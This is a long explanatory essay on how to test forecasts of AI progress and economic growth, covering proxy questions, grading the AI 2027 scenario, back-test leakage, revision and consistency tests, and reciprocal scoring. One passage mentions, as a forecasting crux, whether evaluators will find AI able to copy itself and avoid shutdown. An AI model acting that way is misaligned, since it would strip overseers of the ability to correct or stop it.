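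The next group of questions resolves in 2030 and will provide a better test. The institute can then check whether people who did well over three years also did well over eight, which would give a first estimate of c, though only for the medium term. One of those questions is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed that AGI exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. A yes would favour the experts by 9 to 1, but a no would favour the superforecasters by only 1.09 to 1.

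### Newer forecasts of AI progress

Since then, forecasters have continued to underestimate AI on some measures. In November and December 2025, LEAP's panelists forecast AI's best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% after the survey closed. The institute says the question will resolve at 33% or higher, so the 2030 result can't fall below the experts' median forecast.

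The miss is smaller than it sounds because, as a reader pointed out, the set contained only 15 problems, so 33% means five solved and 14% means about two. At the time of the survey, the four leading models had each solved one problem, for a total of three different problems. GPT-5.2 therefore added two problems to those AI had already solved.

Other forecasters were much more accurate over a similar period. In an AI Digest survey, 421 people, mostly early in their careers and worried about AI, forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the results.

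| | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity tasks) | 62% | 82% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's most important problem | 2% | About 0.6% |

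The benchmark forecasts were mostly good, but the respondents underestimated revenue by almost half and overestimated public concern threefold. So even within AI and over a single year, they predicted benchmarks much better than AI's effects on the economy and public opinion. This gives a ministry reason to doubt growth forecasts inferred from benchmark forecasts.

Half of the respondents expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. They were about as accurate as the respondents who expected this later. Epoch AI explains that some people with later dates expect the same benchmark scores but think they matter less. If two forecasters disagree only about what a high score means, benchmark questions can't show which of them is right.

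Metaculus offers a more direct check on whether a good record helps. It computes a time-weighted median of its users' forecasts and a second forecast that gives more weight to people with better records. On 64 resolved yes-or-no questions about AI, the second forecast did better, with a Brier score of 0.182 against the median's 0.207. On 88 numeric questions, it did slightly worse, with a CRPS of 0.103 against 0.096. Metaculus also adjusts the second forecast towards more extreme probabilities, so the comparison isn't a pure test of track records. It warns that a good record across these questions doesn't guarantee accuracy on any particular question, such as the date of AGI.

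### Grading AI 2027 by its pace

AI 2027 is a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others published in April 2025. In it, AI automates all coding in early 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. Lifland says in the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. He adds that a detailed story is less likely to come true than a vague one, but the details give people specific hypotheses to test.

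A scenario without probabilities can't receive a Brier or log score, so Lifland and Kokotajlo graded AI 2027 by pace in the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). Pace is how fast a quantity moved relative to the scenario's prediction. In February 2026, they found that quantitative measures had progressed at about 65% of the predicted pace and judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on track. By July, they had raised their estimate of the pace to about 75%.

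Lifland and Kokotajlo convert a pace into a date by stretching the timeline. The scenario has 21 months between its publication and the start of 2027. At 65% of the scenario's pace, those months take 32, which moves full coding automation to late 2027, and superintelligence moves to mid-2029. At 75%, the dates would be about August 2027 and December 2028. They also expect computing power and staff to grow more slowly in future, and when they allowed for this in February, they got mid-2028 to mid-2030.

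The pace depends on how the graders combine the predictions. Averaging within categories first gives between 58% and 66%. Averaging the 15 predictions individually gives 75% (unrelated to the July figure), because seven of them concern computing power, which grew mostly as predicted. The pace also depends on which version of the forecast is used. METR's 80% time horizon lengthened at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from the forecasters' model, but at 0.66 times the pace of the originally published graph, which contained an error.

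Revising the estimated starting point can distort the result further. Suppose forecasters thought AI was speeding up research by 20% in early 2025 and predicted 40% by the end of the year, but later learned that the true figures were 5% and 22%. AI's contribution grew by 17 points, or 85% of the predicted gain. Measured from the old starting point, it grew by only 2 points, a pace of 10%. Something similar happened with the real estimate, and its pace came out at just 17%. One of the graders explained on the blog Second Thoughts that this was mostly because they had changed their minds about the level of the speed-up, rather than about how fast it was growing.

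Pace also doesn't show whether a different forecast would have been better. Suppose a rival forecast had predicted half of AI 2027's pace. At an actual pace of 65%, progress would have been 1.3 times as fast as the rival predicted, while AI 2027 would have predicted progress 1.54 times as fast as it was, so the rival would have been closer. At 75%, the ratios are 1.5 and 1.33, and AI 2027 would have been closer. The revision between February and July would therefore have changed which forecast was closer.

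Most importantly, the grades cover 2025, and the controversial part of the scenario comes later, when AI begins to speed up its own development. Someone who expects no such feedback could have made the same predictions for 2025. Lifland and Kokotajlo guess that even at the end of 2026 it will be hard to be very confident whether this takeoff will begin in 2027.

A long-range forecast can fail even when some of its parts prove accurate, as happened with Ajeya Cotra's forecast of advanced AI. A comment on the LessWrong copy of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* quotes a retrospective on it. Cotra came close on how much companies would spend and how much computing power a dollar would buy. But she assumed that better algorithms would make AI training 30% more efficient each year, and the retrospective puts the actual gain at 200%. Over four years, that compounds to a 28-fold difference, enough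 to invalidate the forecast. Someone who checked only her spending and hardware figures would have missed the error.

### Choosing proxy questions

A proxy question is useful if its answer should change the long-run forecast. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) calls such proxies "elusive", and argument alone doesn't seem to be a substitute. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion in the XPT, with incentives to persuade, hardly moved either side.

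The Forecasting Research Institute ran a project in 2023 to look for cruxes, the short-run questions whose answers would most change people's long-run beliefs. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, and reported the results in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. Over eight weeks, the concerned group's median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%.

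Bayes' rule shows how far an answer should move a forecast:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the answer if the long-run event happens ÷ chance of the answer if it doesn't).

Suppose someone gives a catastrophe a 25% chance, or odds of 1 to 3, and thinks some reassuring event before 2030 has a 5% chance of happening if the catastrophe is coming and a 25% chance if it isn't. If the event happens, the odds fall to 1/3 × 5/25 = 1/15, a probability of about 6%. If it doesn't, they rise to 1/3 × 95/75, a probability of about 30%. Rosenberg and colleagues use nearly the same figures to illustrate how informative their better cruxes were.

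The next step is to measure how much an answer is worth before anyone knows what it will be. If q is the current forecast, and q₁ and q₀ are the forecasts after a yes and a no, then

value = P(yes) × (q₁ − q)² + P(no) × (q₀ − q)².

This is also how much the answer should improve the expected Brier score of the long-run forecast. Its maximum is q(1 − q), the value of learning the long-run outcome itself. In the example, it is 0.0088 out of a possible 0.1875, or about 5%. The choice of scoring rule matters when the long-run event is rare. Rosenberg and colleagues also describe a sceptic whose forecast would rise from 1% to 3.37% if an event with a 20% chance happened and fall to 0.41% if it didn't. The answer is worth 1.4% of the maximum under the Brier score and 9% under the log score.

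In the ministry's case, suppose the economist gives a growth boom in the 2040s a 5% chance and the AI researcher gives it 30%. One proxy is whether AI will pass a hard programming test by 2030. Both think this has a 95% chance if a boom is coming and an 85% chance if it isn't. Another is whether US labour productivity will grow by more than 3% a year from 2027 to 2030. Both give this a 40% chance if a boom is coming and a 5% chance if it isn't.

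| Proxy question | AI researcher's 30% becomes | Economist's 5% becomes |
|---|---|---|
| AI passes the programming test | 32% if yes, 13% if no | 6% if yes, 2% if no |
| Productivity grows by over 3% a year | 77% if yes, 21% if no | 30% if yes, 3% if no |

To the researcher, the productivity question is worth about ten times as much as the programming test. The ministry could learn a lot about the future from the answer, but it wouldn't end the disagreement between its advisers. Both agree on what the answer means, so a yes multiplies both their odds by eight and widens the gap between their forecasts from 25 to 47 percentage points.

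In the 2023 project, little that could resolve by 2030 was expected to close the gap between concerned participants and sceptics. One of the best questions was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The answer would, in expectation, narrow the gap between typical members of the two groups from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. Two often-discussed topics, progress in many AI capabilities and AI's near-term economic effects, were not strong cruxes. This makes sense because both groups already gave powerful AI about a 90% chance of arriving by 2100 and disagreed about what would happen afterwards.

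The productivity question could still be a good proxy for growth, since a crux for one long-run question needn't be a crux for another. But the likelihoods are only opinions, and someone who is wrong about the long run may also be wrong about what would count as evidence for it. The ministry also can't simply add up the value of several cruxes, because the cruxes may be correlated. Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how correlated theirs are.

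### Back-tests of AI forecasters

A language model with no information about events after 2023 could forecast 2024 and 2025 today, and a scorer could mark its answers without waiting. But it is hard to make sure that the model has no later information. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, by Paleka, Goel and colleagues, describes several ways in which such information leaks in.

The choice of questions in a back-test can reveal the answers. In 2021, someone could reasonably have asked whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. A model given this question in a 2025 back-test can infer that the answer is no, because the result is already known and she would not have turned 100 until 2026. Likewise, if a question about whether something will happen by 2050 has already resolved, the answer is almost certainly yes. Paleka and colleagues found that such questions made up at least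 3.8% of one published set and 10% of another. If a model gets a perfect Brier score of 0 on 10% of questions and 0.20 on the rest, its average improves from 0.20 to 0.18. That difference is as large as the reported gap between superforecasters and GPT-4.5 on ForecastBench.

Writing questions from old news causes a similar problem, because newspapers mostly report things that happened. One question in such a set was whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Nobody would have thought to ask this beforehand, so a forecaster could guess from the question that the answer is yes.

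Search engines can also leak information from after the forecast date. Many AI forecasters look up news before answering, and scorers try to limit them to pages from before that date. But publishers update old pages without changing the date. Paleka and colleagues found a page dated January 2024 that highlighted a Nobel Peace Prize from that October. Even correctly dated pages can hint at later events, because today's search engine ranks them by what turned out to matter. A search for "wuhan" restricted to pages from before December 2018 prominently showed the city's virology institute, which became famous only during the pandemic.

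The model's training data may also run past the cutoff date its developer states. One version of GPT-4o gave October 2023 as its cutoff. When the researchers told it that the cutoff was November, it described a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi on 15 November. They concede that the date could have been a guess, since newspapers in October had discussed a possible visit. A model may also have had access to human forecasts of the same questions, in which case it could match human accuracy just by copying them.

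Scorers can prevent some of these leaks by using only questions that would be settled by the time of the test whichever way they turned out, and by limiting searches to a fixed archive of pages saved by the forecast date. The safest way to keep the model from already knowing the answers is to ask only about events after its release. But a ten-year back-test in 2026 would then need a model from 2016, when language models couldn't yet answer questions like these.

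Researchers could instead train a new model only on texts from before 1990 and ask it about the following 30 years. They would still choose its design and questions with hindsight, much like the academics who tested a modern valuation ratio on returns from 1891. Live tests such as ForecastBench avoid most of the leakage, but researchers must again wait for the outcomes. Good Judgment notes that only a fraction of ForecastBench's questions have resolved so far, mostly those with the shortest horizons.

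## Testing forecasts by their revisions and their consistency

Even with proxy questions, the finance ministry has to wait a few years for answers. It can find some mistakes before any outcome is known by checking how a forecaster's numbers change over time and whether they are consistent with each other.

### Why revisions should be unpredictable

Suppose the AI researcher gives AGI by 2035 a 40% chance but expects to say 50% next year. Whatever makes the researcher expect that is a reason to say 50% now.

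To put this formally, let X be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and let pₜ be the expected value of X given everything the forecaster knows at time t. Next year the forecaster will know more, but averaging over everything he or she might learn leads back to today's forecast:

E[pₜ₊₁ | known at t] = E[ E[X | known at t + 1] | known at t ] = E[X | known at t] = pₜ.

The expected revision is therefore zero. Past revisions shouldn't help predict the next one, because the forecaster already knows them. The same holds for a growth forecast if X is the growth rate and the forecaster states the mean.

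Nordhaus (1987), in *Forecasting Efficiency*, tested whether successive revisions to forecasts of the economy, energy consumption and oil prices were correlated. The correlation was positive in 50 of 51 tests. Forecasters who had just raised a forecast tended to raise it again, which suggests that they took in news too slowly.

The rule doesn't apply to medians, which matters because people usually state AI forecasts as median dates. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 60% chance of arriving in 2030 and a 40% chance of arriving in 2060, and a decisive experiment next year will show which. The median is 2030 today. Next year it will be 2030 with 60% probability and 2060 with 40%, or 2042 on average. The forecaster can therefore expect the median to move 12 years later without having made any mistake. The mean is 2042 today and, on average, will still be 2042 next year. Testing the probability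 of arrival by a fixed date is safer because it avoids this problem.

### How much a forecaster should move

Revisions can also be too large or too small. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) compares the movement in a forecast with the fall in its uncertainty. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in the probability p. Uncertainty is p(1 − p), which is highest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%. For a rational forecaster, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty, because people should revise a forecast only when they learn something, and learning makes them more certain on average.

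The proof takes one line of algebra. If a forecast goes from p to p′, then

(p′ − p)² − [p(1 − p) − p′(1 − p′)] = (2p − 1)(p − p′).

The left side is movement minus the fall in uncertainty, which is called excess movement. The right side has an expected value of zero because p′ equals p on average.

Here is the calculation for a probability that goes from 20% to 50%, 30% and then 60%.

| Revision | Movement | Fall in uncertainty | Excess movement |
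|---|---|---|---|
| 20% to 50% | 0.09 | −0.09 | 0.18 |
| 50% to 30% | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| 30% to 60% | 0.09 | −0.03 | 0.12 |
| Total | 0.22 | −0.08 | 0.30 |

This forecaster revised the forecast a lot and ended up less certain than at the start. Under the formula, excess movement is positive when a forecast moves towards 50%, negative when it moves away, and zero when the revision starts at exactly 50%.

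Once the question resolves, no uncertainty is left, so total movement should on average equal the initial uncertainty, here 0.16. The last step, from 60% to 100% or 0%, brings the total to 0.38 if the event happens and 0.58 if it doesn't. Both are well above 0.16, but neither is enough to show that the forecaster is irrational. Since movement can't be negative, a total of 0.58 or more can occur in up to 28% of cases without pushing the average above 0.16. Augenblick and Rabin derive a sharper bound, under which a single series starting at 20% would need a total of about 2.2, or some 24 swings of 30 points each, before we could reject rationality at the 5% level.

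It is even harder to show that a forecaster moves too little. Augenblick and Rabin give the example of a politician who will win unless he makes a gaffe before election day. His chance of winning rises slightly each day he doesn't make one. If he never does, the forecast rises to 100% in small steps, with almost no movement, even though the forecaster was right at every step.

The test works better on many series at once. Augenblick and Rabin applied it to 593,218 forecasts that 3,408 people made about 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. Movement was 20% higher than the fall in uncertainty. Reporting errors could explain this only if they were implausibly large, with a standard deviation of 13 percentage points for a forecast near 50%. Excess movement was also a fairly stable trait, with a correlation of 0.71 between the two halves of a year among people who forecast more often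 than average. Prices on the betting exchange Betfair had a much smaller excess of about 5%, or 1% without the smallest trades.

Nordhaus found that forecasters revised too slowly, while these forecasters revised too much. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) offer a possible explanation in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*. In an experiment and in data from betting and financial markets, people overreacted to weak evidence and underreacted to strong evidence. Someone forecasting AI could therefore revise too much after every model release and still be too slow to accept a lasting change in the pace of progress.

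To test revisions to a growth forecast, the ministry also needs to record the economist's stated uncertainty. Growth has no fixed scale like the 0 to 1 of a probability, so even very large revisions might be reasonable if the possible outcomes are far enough apart. For a forecast of a number, expected movement equals the expected fall in variance. If the economist's forecast for 2050 has a standard deviation of 2 points, the squared revisions up to and including the outcome should add up to 4 on average. Revising by a full point every year for 24 years would give a total of 24.

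### Why AI dates drift

A forecaster thinks AGI has a 5% chance of arriving in any given year if it hasn't arrived already. With ten years to go, the chance of AGI by the deadline is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. If AGI doesn't arrive and the forecaster learns nothing else, the forecast falls to 37% after one year, 34% after two and 23% after five. These forecasts would fail a simple version of Nordhaus's test because the revisions all go the same way. But each year there was also a 5% chance, in the forecaster's view, that the forecast would jump to 100%, which balances the small declines. Every record of AGI forecasts so far comes from years in which AGI didn't arrive, so none includes that jump.

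The median date moves too. In this example it is always about 13.5 years away, so it slips by a full year every year. More generally, let F(t) be the probability that the forecaster originally gave to arrival by time t. If AGI hasn't arrived by then, and there is no other news, the new median is the date m at which

F(m) = (1 + F(t)) / 2.

As t increases, F(t) rises and the forecast date m moves later. A forecaster whose date stays the same for years must have either received good news about AI progress or failed to update.

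The median date of a forecast can move later simply because time passes without the event. In August 2025, the median on Metaculus's question *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested* (Anthony, 2020) was 19 April 2027. Forecasters gave a 25% chance of arrival by 9 January 2026 and a 75% chance by 5 June 2030. When January 2026 passed without such a system, the first 25% was ruled out, and the median of the remaining probability was the point that had originally marked 62.5%. If the probability between April 2027 and June 2030 was evenly spread, that point was in November 2028. So the median could have slipped by a year and a half in five months without anyone becoming more pessimistic about AI.

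Copies of the page with different numbers of forecasters show how the median actually moved.

| Forecasters | Median date |
|---|---|
| 1,516 | November 2027 |
| 1,531 | May 2027 |
| 1,663 | May 2027 |
| 1,674 | April 2027 |
| About 1,700 | October 2027 |
| About 1,800 | September 2027 |
| About 1,800 | August 2028 |

The copy of the Metaculus forecast with a median of November 2027 is almost certainly older than the one showing April 2027, because it had only 1,516 forecasters. The sequence April 2027, November 2027, August 2028 is therefore not good evidence that the forecast slipped steadily. The order of the last two rows is also unclear, because their forecaster counts are about the same. A revision test needs a date for every forecast, and this record doesn't reliably provide one.

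Even with reliable dates, a large jump in a median can look more irrational than it is. The Decoder reported that the median for Metaculus's stricter question about general AI moved from mid-2057 to October 2031 within a year. If the probability of arrival by 2035 rose from 25% to 58% in that year, the change would add 0.11 to movement, well below the initial uncertainty of 0.19. A 26-year jump in the median is therefore no evidence of irrationality.

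### When the forecasters or the question change

The argument about revisions applies to one person answering one question, but many AI forecasts come from groups whose members change. AI Impacts, which surveys researchers about the future of AI, asked when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Respondents gave this an even chance of happening by 2061 in the 2016 survey, by 2060 in 2022 and by 2047 in 2023. The 13-year shift to an earlier date came soon after the release of ChatGPT, so news probably explains much of it. But the 2022 survey had 738 respondents from two conferences, while the 2023 survey had 2,778 from six publication venues, so the average may also have moved because different people answered.

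LEAP, the standing expert panel, avoids this by comparing the same people's answers over time. In mid-2025 and again in spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panelists how important AI will be by 2040, using a ten-level scale by the statistician Nate Silver. Credit cards are at level 7 and electricity at level 8. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three-quarters of participants stayed within one level of their first answer.

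Both averages rose, but everyone had seen the same nine months of AI news, so this is close to a single observation, as it is when forecasters share an outcome. Rational forecasters can all revise upward after one surprise. If they kept revising upward in each new wave, it would start to look like the slow updating that Nordhaus found.

The AI Futures Project's dates for superintelligence are even harder to test, because they are one scenario's date and two rescalings of it, which may not match what Kokotajlo or Lifland believed at the time. The dates moved from the end of 2027 to mid-2029 and then back to about December 2028, but this doesn't necessarily show that the forecasters overreacted and then partly corrected themselves. A fair test would track one person's probability of superintelligence by a fixed date, using the same definition each time.

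### Forecasts that cannot all be true

The other test compares forecasts made at the same time. Some rules are obvious. AGI by 2035 can't be less likely than AGI by 2030, and the chances of an event happening and not happening must add up to 100%. Violations are harder to notice when a forecast combines several questions.

Say the AI researcher gives these three answers, perhaps in different surveys:

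- AGI has a 40% chance of arriving by 2035.
- If it does, growth in the 2040s has an 80% chance of averaging more than 5%.
- Overall, growth in the 2040s has a 10% chance of averaging more than 5%.

The first two answers imply a 0.4 × 0.8 = 32% chance of AGI by 2035 followed by fast growth. The overall chance of fast growth must be at least that high, whatever the researcher thinks would happen without AGI. So at least one of the three answers is wrong, although the arithmetic can't show which.

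Averages must fit together as well:

mean growth = P(AGI) × mean growth with AGI + P(no AGI) × mean growth without it.

If the researcher gives AGI a 40% chance and expects growth of 10% a year with AGI and 2.5% overall, growth without AGI would have to be (2.5 − 0.4 × 10)/0.6 = −2.5% a year. Few people expect the economy to shrink by more than a fifth over a decade just because AGI hasn't arrived. If the researcher actually expects 2% growth without AGI, the overall mean should be 5.2%. To keep it at 2.5%, the researcher would have to cut either the chance of AGI to about 6% or growth with AGI to 3.25%. A ministry would learn a lot from which one the researcher changed.

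This check also fails for medians. If AGI has a 40% chance, and growth follows N(2, 1) without it and N(10, 4) with it, the overall mean is 5.2% but the overall median is only about 2.9%. A forecaster who states medians of 2%, 10% and 2.9% is therefore consistent. Surveys such as the one by Karger and colleagues report medians, so a reader who averages the scenario forecasts could wrongly conclude that they contradict the overall forecast.

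Comparing answers to differently worded questions can also expose real contradictions. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, the combined forecasts gave an even chance that machines could do every task by 2047 and every occupation by 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so the second date shouldn't be later than the first. The combined forecasts are therefore inconsistent, whether or not any individual researcher's were.

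### Checking language models

Language models are convenient subjects for consistency tests because researchers can ask them thousands of related questions. The model also answers each question separately, so it can't adjust one answer to fit another as a person might.

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, tested two OpenAI models on 380 forecasting questions and their variants. They scored each violation from 0 to 1 and called it strong if it exceeded 0.2. A strong violation of the first check below means the two probabilities added up to more than 120% or less than 80%.

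| Check | Strong violations, GPT-3.5-turbo | Strong violations, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite add up to 100% | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Rewording a question doesn't change the answer | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Quantities that can only rise, or only fall, do so | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| P(A given B) × P(B) = P(B given A) × P(A) | 68.6% | 58.8% |

Models failed the third check by predicting, for instance, that the world record for the 100 metres would get slower. GPT-4 was much more consistent than its predecessor except on the last check, which involves conditional probabilities. Both models are now old, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones.

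Fluri and colleagues also tried to make the models more consistent. When they told GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite, strong violations of the first check fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but violations of the rewording check rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. The instruction improved GPT-4's results on the check it targeted without making the model more consistent in general.

### Whether consistent forecasters are more accurate

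Consistency would be far more useful to the ministry if it also indicated accuracy. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) compared the two using ten consistency checks and eight language models with different prompts. The questions resolved in mid-2024, after the models' training data ended.

They measured inconsistency by the profit that somebody could guarantee by betting against the forecaster. Suppose a model gives both the Democrats and the Republicans a 60% chance of winning an election. A bettor can sell it a $1 ticket on each party for 60 cents, collect $1.20 and pay out at most $1. The researchers' version uses a market whose prices respond to trades according to the log score. For a probability p of an event and q of its opposite, the guaranteed profit is

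−2 log( √(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q) )

which is zero when p + q = 1. Stating 50% and 60% gives about 0.01. Stating 89% and 1% gives about 0.06, although both pairs miss 100% by ten points. As with the log score, errors near certainty cost more.

The correlations below are between inconsistency and the Brier score. Since lower is better for both, a positive correlation means that more consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate.

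| Measure | Questions from forecasting platforms | Questions from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| The same rule with three events | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| An event and its opposite add up to 100% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| All ten checks together | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Error rate on the MMLU exam, for comparison | 0.55 | 0.38 |

The checks on conditional probabilities tracked accuracy best, and they matter most for forecasts of growth given AGI. The best result is partly luck because it was picked from ten checks, but the first rule also did well on both sets of questions under a second measure of inconsistency (0.87 and 0.69). Simpler checks were unreliable. On the news questions, models whose probabilities for an event and its opposite came closer to summing to 1 were, if anything, slightly less accurate.

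As Paleka and colleagues acknowledge, much of the correlation probably reflects general ability, since better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate. Their sample of models is small, and the questions resolved within months. They have published 3,000 checks on questions that resolve by the end of 2028, which will give some evidence about longer horizons. Nobody has shown that the relationship holds over decades, or for economists and AI researchers.

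The researchers built a system that asked GPT-4o-mini several related questions and adjusted the answers to make them consistent. Its forecasts became more consistent on the checks it had used, but they didn't reliably do better on other checks or become more accurate. A ministry that rewarded its advisers for consistency would probably see the same result, because advisers can make their forecasts consistent without learning anything about AI. For example, an adviser could pass several of the checks by answering 50% to every question.

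Both tests can also miss a forecaster who reasons correctly from false beliefs. When Augenblick and Rabin simulated forecasters who updated correctly but started at 60% when they should have started at 50%, their test rejected about 6% of samples of 100 series, almost the same as for faultless forecasters. Similarly, an economist could give a growth boom in the 2040s a 1% chance every year and keep every related forecast consistent with it, so neither test would find a fault. If the boom comes, the revision from 1% to 100% will be strong evidence against the economist, but by then the ministry will already know the outcome.

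## Scoring forecasts against other people's forecasts

Intersubjective scoring gives forecasters a better score the closer they come to someone else's forecast, whereas tests of revisions and consistency compare a forecaster's numbers only with each other. Within days, the finance ministry could use intersubjective scoring to rate its economist's and its AI researcher's forecasts of growth in 2050.

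The approach also works for questions that never resolve. If laboratories pause, nobody will find out how far AI would have advanced by 2030 without the pause, and a prize for predicting human extinction would have no value after the event. When the outcome will be known in time, scoring against it is better. Lehmann (2024) reviews more than 25 methods in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* and points out that a proper scoring rule makes honesty the best strategy whatever other people do. When the score depends on other people's reports, honesty may be the best strategy only if they are honest too.

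### Reciprocal scoring

Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, proposed a method with four steps:

1. The organisers recruit forecasters with strong records on questions that have already resolved.
2. They divide the forecasters into two panels that cannot communicate with each other.
3. Everyone forecasts the quantity, knowing that the score will depend on the other panel's median.
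4. Once both panels have finished, each forecaster receives a prize that shrinks with the squared distance between his or her forecast and that median.

The panels can't agree on an answer beforehand, so each forecaster has to guess what the other panel will say. If that panel's members are carefully trying to work out the truth, the best way to match them is to do the same.

But forecasters who are rewarded for matching each other can also agree on an answer other than the truth. In an example from the paper, three people forecast how many deaths pandemics will cause over the next century, and win a prize only if they all give the same number. They could all say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Each answer is an equilibrium because nobody gains by departing from it if the others have settled on it. Only 500 million remains an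 equilibrium if everyone knows that at least one person will always do the modelling, and everyone thinks the prize is worth the effort and expects serious work to lead them all to the same number.

People can study AI and growth seriously and still reach different forecasts. The ministry's two advisers have both thought hard about 2050, and one forecasts 2% growth while the other forecasts 10%. A panel of economists would favor the first forecast and a panel of AI researchers might favor the second, so the choice of panel may decide which forecast scores better.

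Karger and colleagues also give a formal model. Each forecaster makes an independent, unbiased estimate of the truth, which is more precise the more effort he or she puts in. Forecasters care about being right, with weight a, and about the prize, with weight π. Their best report is

f = (a × own estimate of the truth + π × expected average of the others' forecasts) / (a + π).

Because the other estimates are also unbiased, a forecaster expects their average to equal his or her own. The two terms are then equal, and the forecaster reports honestly. A larger prize only makes forecasters work harder.

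This result depends on the model's assumption that forecasters share no starting belief about the answer, but for growth they do share one, the historical average. Suppose everyone starts with a normal distribution that has a mean of 2% and a standard deviation of 1 point, then makes a private estimate with a standard error of 1 point. A forecaster whose private estimate is 6% should now believe 4%, halfway between the two. That forecaster expects the others' private estimates to average 4% too, which would move the others' beliefs only halfway from 2%, to about 3%. To match them, the forecaster would have to report 3%. If the others reason the same way, everyone's report moves further towards 2%. When people care equally about the truth and the prize, the forecaster who believes 4% reports 3.3%. When they care only about the prize, private estimates have no effect on reports, and everyone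 might as well say 2%.

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, find the same pull towards the shared starting belief for yes-or-no questions.

Karger and colleagues suggest using large teams whose members share what they find. If each person on a panel of 50 has an independent 10% chance of discovering an obscure article, there is a 0.5% chance that they all miss it. A forecaster who has read it can expect the other panel's median to reflect it. This works for published evidence, but not for confidential results from an AI company, which the whole panel might miss.

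### Two experiments

In June 2021, Karger and colleagues asked people recruited online to forecast ten quantities for the end of that month, including Covid cases, the oil price and the temperature in New York. They excluded 195 people, mostly for failing checks or rushing, which left 1,284. They randomly assigned participants to three groups. In the first, the five people whose forecasts were closest to the outcomes won $100 each. In the second, the prizes went to the five whose forecasts were closest to those of a panel of 17 superforecasters. In the third, the control group, the prizes went to five people chosen at random.

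Participants gave five percentiles for each quantity. The figures below are each group's median error, measured in standard deviations from the control group's mean. Lower is better.

| Group | People | Error of the 50th percentile | Error of all five percentiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random prizes | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Prizes for matching superforecasters | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Prizes for matching outcomes | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 |
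| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 |

Scored on the 50th percentile, people who tried to match the superforecasters did as well as people who tried to match the outcomes (p = 0.40), and clearly better than the control group. They also spent about as long on the task. Scored on all five percentiles, they did slightly worse than the outcome group (p = 0.03). The five-percentile score squares the distance between each percentile and the outcome, so unlike the pinball loss, it favours narrow ranges. The outcome group's typical range was narrower on eight of the ten questions, which may explain some of its lead.

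Lehmann objects that this experiment didn't test the mechanism, because participants predicted the forecasts of superforecasters rather than each other's. The researchers scored the superforecasters against the outcomes, and participants could reasonably expect them to know better. The result is good evidence that people forecast carefully when predicting the forecasts of a more accurate panel. But it provides little evidence about two equally skilled panels that each try to guess the other's forecasts, especially on questions where neither has a track record.

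The second study did have two panels predict each other's forecasts. In the summer of 2020, two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of Covid in 2020 and 2021, and how 13 policies or combinations of policies would change the 2020 figure. They considered fewer policies for 2021. The teams agreed closely on which policies would save the most lives, with a rank correlation of 0.83 for 2020. Their favourite was a combination of a mask mandate, mask production and a three-week stay-at-home order, which they expected to prevent more than 40,000 deaths in 2020.

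Nobody can check that figure, but the forecasts of total deaths can now be compared with reported deaths. The median forecast across both teams was 280,000 deaths for 2020, and the country reported just under 379,000. The median for 2021 was about 110,000, and the country had reported nearly 317,000 by the end of September. Nobody could have told from the teams' close agreement about policies that they were too optimistic about the pandemic.

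Afterwards, 7 of the 19 participants who completed a survey said they had sometimes reported something other than their true belief. They put the average difference at 15%, so the incentive to misreport forecasts probably affects what some people report in practice.

### When everyone underestimates AI

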